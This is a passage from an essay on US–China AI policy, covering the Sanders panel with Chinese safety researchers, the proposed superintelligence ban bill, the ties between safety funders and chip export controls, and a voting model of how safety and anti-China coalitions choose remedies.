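Bernie Sanders's panel of April 29 fits the containment reading even less well, because he invited Chinese scientists to tell Americans how dangerous AI is. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined from China. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

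According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said nobody yet had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe. He thought a perfectly safe AI might be mathematically impossible, so the aim should be to make AI as safe as possible. Xue called international efforts fragmented and not very effective. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and the rivalry between the major AI countries. He also rejected the idea that the United States and China were in an AI race, and suggested they look for "safe zones" where their interests coincided, such as safety standards.

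Neither man criticised Chinese policy much, and Xue described it as balanced, with some weaknesses. Both had served on a committee that helped draft China's AI principles. Their presence shows that some Chinese experts with official standing share the fear of losing control of AI, but it doesn't show that the government would accept a limit.

American critics objected to the guest list. Bessent wrote before the event that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States "set the global standard", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. The investor Marc Andreessen also complained. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

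Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark is one of the clearest statements of the rule-setting motive by any American official. But he directed it at Senator Sanders, who was warning about catastrophe. A Chinese critic can fairly quote the remark as evidence of what Bessent wants, but it also shows that Sanders wants something else.

In September Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls "the corporate death penalty".

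The bill would stop American laboratories first, because they are ahead and American courts have jurisdiction over them. If China continued, the United States would give up its lead. That is a much greater sacrifice than anything in the state laws, although Sanders and Casar own no laboratory and their constituents would bear only part of the loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass, but several employees of AI companies supported it anyway. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

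But Sanders and Casar haven't ruled out restrictions on China. Their bill would direct the government to use international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. In March Sanders had introduced a separate bill to stop the construction of large AI data centres. It would also restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki.

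China could therefore lose access to American hardware under Sanders's proposals, but it could regain access by accepting similar limits. No current American chip control allows this. A Chinese official worried about discourse power would notice that Americans would decide which laws count as comparable. But a country seeking a permanent advantage would be unlikely to start by banning its own most advanced models.

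### From safety grants to chip controls

The containment reading is better supported when it connects the AI safety movement to the chip controls through CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI, gave CSET $55 million when the centre opened in 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run an American intelligence research agency and worked at an Oxford institute that studied existential risk.

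In 2020, CSET researchers Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that the United States and its allies should restrict exports of chipmaking tools to keep China dependent on those countries for advanced chips. Several of CSET's staff then entered the Biden administration. Matheny coordinated policy on technology and national security at the White House until 2022, and Khan worked on technology at the National Security Council. Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, directed the council's technology policy when the October 2022 controls came out and later joined Anthropic. Buchanan led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity before he went to the White House, and he signed the July letter as a consultant to Anthropic.

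RAND's connection to the 2022 controls is weaker. Matheny became its president in July 2022, three months before the controls, and Open Philanthropy's largest AI grants to RAND came in 2023. Politico reported that RAND staff helped draft President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The clearest evidence of RAND's influence in that period therefore concerns a domestic restraint, although some of its researchers have also argued for chip controls.

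These links show that people with safety funding were in a position to shape the controls, but not that the money caused the controls. Trump's first administration had already cut Huawei off from many advanced chips in 2020 and pressed the Netherlands to withhold the best chipmaking machines from China, so some kind of control was likely whatever Open Philanthropy did. The CSET researchers may have made more difference to the design of the controls, by persuading officials that chips for training AI were the ones that mattered.

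Some safety organisations still lobby for chip controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that also campaigns for rules on American developers, has supported the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act. Nvidia has blamed such efforts on AI "doomers", treating the safety movement and the campaign for chip controls as the same thing, as Chinese newspapers do.

### Did fear of misuse turn into fear of China?

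Paul Triolo, who works for a consultancy that advises companies on China, thinks the safety movement strayed from its original purpose. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written for The Cairo Review in mid-2025, he traces the controls to two sources. One was "compute governance", the proposal to control AI through the hardware it needs. He credits researchers including Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, with developing it in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The other was Washington strategists' interest in "choke points", technologies that a rival can't easily get elsewhere.

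Triolo says the early concern was that anyone, including terrorists, might misuse advanced AI. Around 2021 and 2022 it "morphed" into a concern that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse AI or be the first to develop AI with human-level abilities. Hardware controls that researchers had proposed for a general danger became a way to slow China. He accepts that the worry about terrorists may have been right, but thinks applying the same remedy to China was a mistake.

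His reasons are that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the army, and that nobody can set global safety rules without them. He also argues that the controls make war over Taiwan more likely, because Chinese leaders might act there if they thought American companies were about to win with chips made on the island. He recalls that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a race with China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

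Triolo's account of the change is too simple. CSET was recommending controls aimed at China by 2020, before he says the focus shifted, and its founders included people from the security services. Two groups with different concerns may have come to support the same remedy, rather than one group changing its mind. Triolo is right, though, that Amodei's own emphasis changed.

Defenders of the controls can also reply that a government is one of the actors that might misuse AI. The 2018 report covered surveillance and the manipulation of public opinion as well as terrorism, so concern about an authoritarian state was already part of the subject. The computing thresholds in Biden's order and in the American state laws also came from the idea of compute governance, contrary to Triolo's claim that officials applied it almost exclusively to China.

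His argument that the developers are civilian is even weaker, since an army can use a civilian company's model. He also predicted that the controls would prevent progress on international safety. That looks too strong now that the two governments have opened a dialogue with the controls in place, though the dialogue has not yet produced any limits.

The replies don't justify limiting a whole country's chip imports. That is a poor way to stop a terrorist, who can download a Chinese model or misuse an American one. Officials thinking mainly about terrorists would have concentrated on who could use or steal dangerous models. Triolo's account explains this mismatch better than the view that safety was the officials' main concern all along.

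Triolo would start by opening talks about advanced AI and admitting Chinese companies to the industry's safety forum. He also suggests relaxing controls on chips for running finished models to build confidence. Supporters of the controls who want an agreement with China could test his approach by offering to relax one such control in return for a specific safety measure.

### How a coalition chooses the remedy

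Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists wanted the same law. The American coalition on AI is looser, because the people who fear catastrophe want several measures and the people who want to beat China want only some of them. The measures that pass are usually those both groups support.

Consider a hypothetical legislature of 100 members. Thirty fear catastrophe and will vote for both chip controls and limits on American developers. Another 45 want to beat China and support only the chip controls. The remaining 25 oppose both.

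| Measure | Votes from those who fear catastrophe | Votes from those who want to beat China | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | 30 | 45 | 75 | Passes |
| Limits on American developers | 30 | 0 | 30 | Fails |

The legislature now restrains only China, although 40% of the votes for the controls came from legislators who sincerely fear catastrophe. Those legislators can supply much of the public argument, for example that a careless laboratory could endanger everyone. The other 45 who voted for the controls decide which remedies can pass, so they don't need to believe that argument.

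In Washington, too, chip controls have advanced further than safety rules. By early December 2026, Congress was about to tighten the controls, as Amodei had asked, but AI companies could still choose whether to use the outside evaluators he wanted, and no federal law limited the pace of development. Trump had likewise kept the chip controls when he revoked Biden's AI order.

In the example, the 30 worried legislators have considerable bargaining power, because the controls would get only 45 votes without them. They could refuse to support the controls unless the other 45 accepted a limit on American companies. Safety groups have less bargaining power in the real Congress, because a chip bill that a committee approves by 42 votes to 2 could lose many of those votes and still pass.

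The safety groups' weak bargaining position makes it harder to blame them for the outcome, but it also means they may be giving a good reason for a policy that would pass without them. They can see by now which half of their programme Congress likes. A group that still campaigns just as hard for that half probably wants the controls for their own sake, perhaps because it also fears what the Chinese government would do with advanced AI.

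Anthropic makes the problem worse when it doesn't push as hard for limits on itself as for limits on China. Charlie Bullock says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was the draft that leaked in October. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have let the government block a dangerous model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. If he keeps that promise, we should see Anthropic's lobbyists ask Congress for limits on the company as often as they ask for limits on China.

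### Do Chinese commentators make these distinctions?

Some Chinese commentators distinguish between these Western groups, but the state newspapers mostly don't. China Daily treated Amodei, Altman and Musk as partners in a coordinated plan. Qi's September commentary went further, arguing in its title that the American dispute between slowing down and carrying on was "not real conflict". That may be true for a Chinese chip buyer, who loses his supplier whichever side wins. But it is plainly wrong about Sanders and Trump, who disagree about whether American laboratories should be allowed to continue.

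Chinese academics have distinguished more carefully among Western groups. Xue's institute at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance (2026), described the Sanders panel as a joint warning by leading scholars from the two countries. Pekingnology, an English-language newsletter about China, published the whole discussion and reported the attacks on Sanders from Bessent, Fox News and the Washington Post, so its readers could see how divided the Americans were.

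The angry technologists whom Zhang described fall somewhere in between, since they aimed their anger mainly at Anthropic.

State newspapers also have a reason not to dwell on American divisions. A reader who knew that Americans had proposed to ban their own superintelligence might ask what the Chinese government would offer in return. We can't tell whether the editors leave out such proposals for that reason or because they find Amodei a better target. He has much more power over AI than Sanders does, and he does want to restrict China.

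Western writers make the same mistake about China. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but it came from the Global Times editorial. Americans who think Xi personally rejected a slowdown may give up on an agreement too early. Chinese officials may miss the Americans most willing to accept limits on their own country if they think Sanders and Bessent want the same thing.
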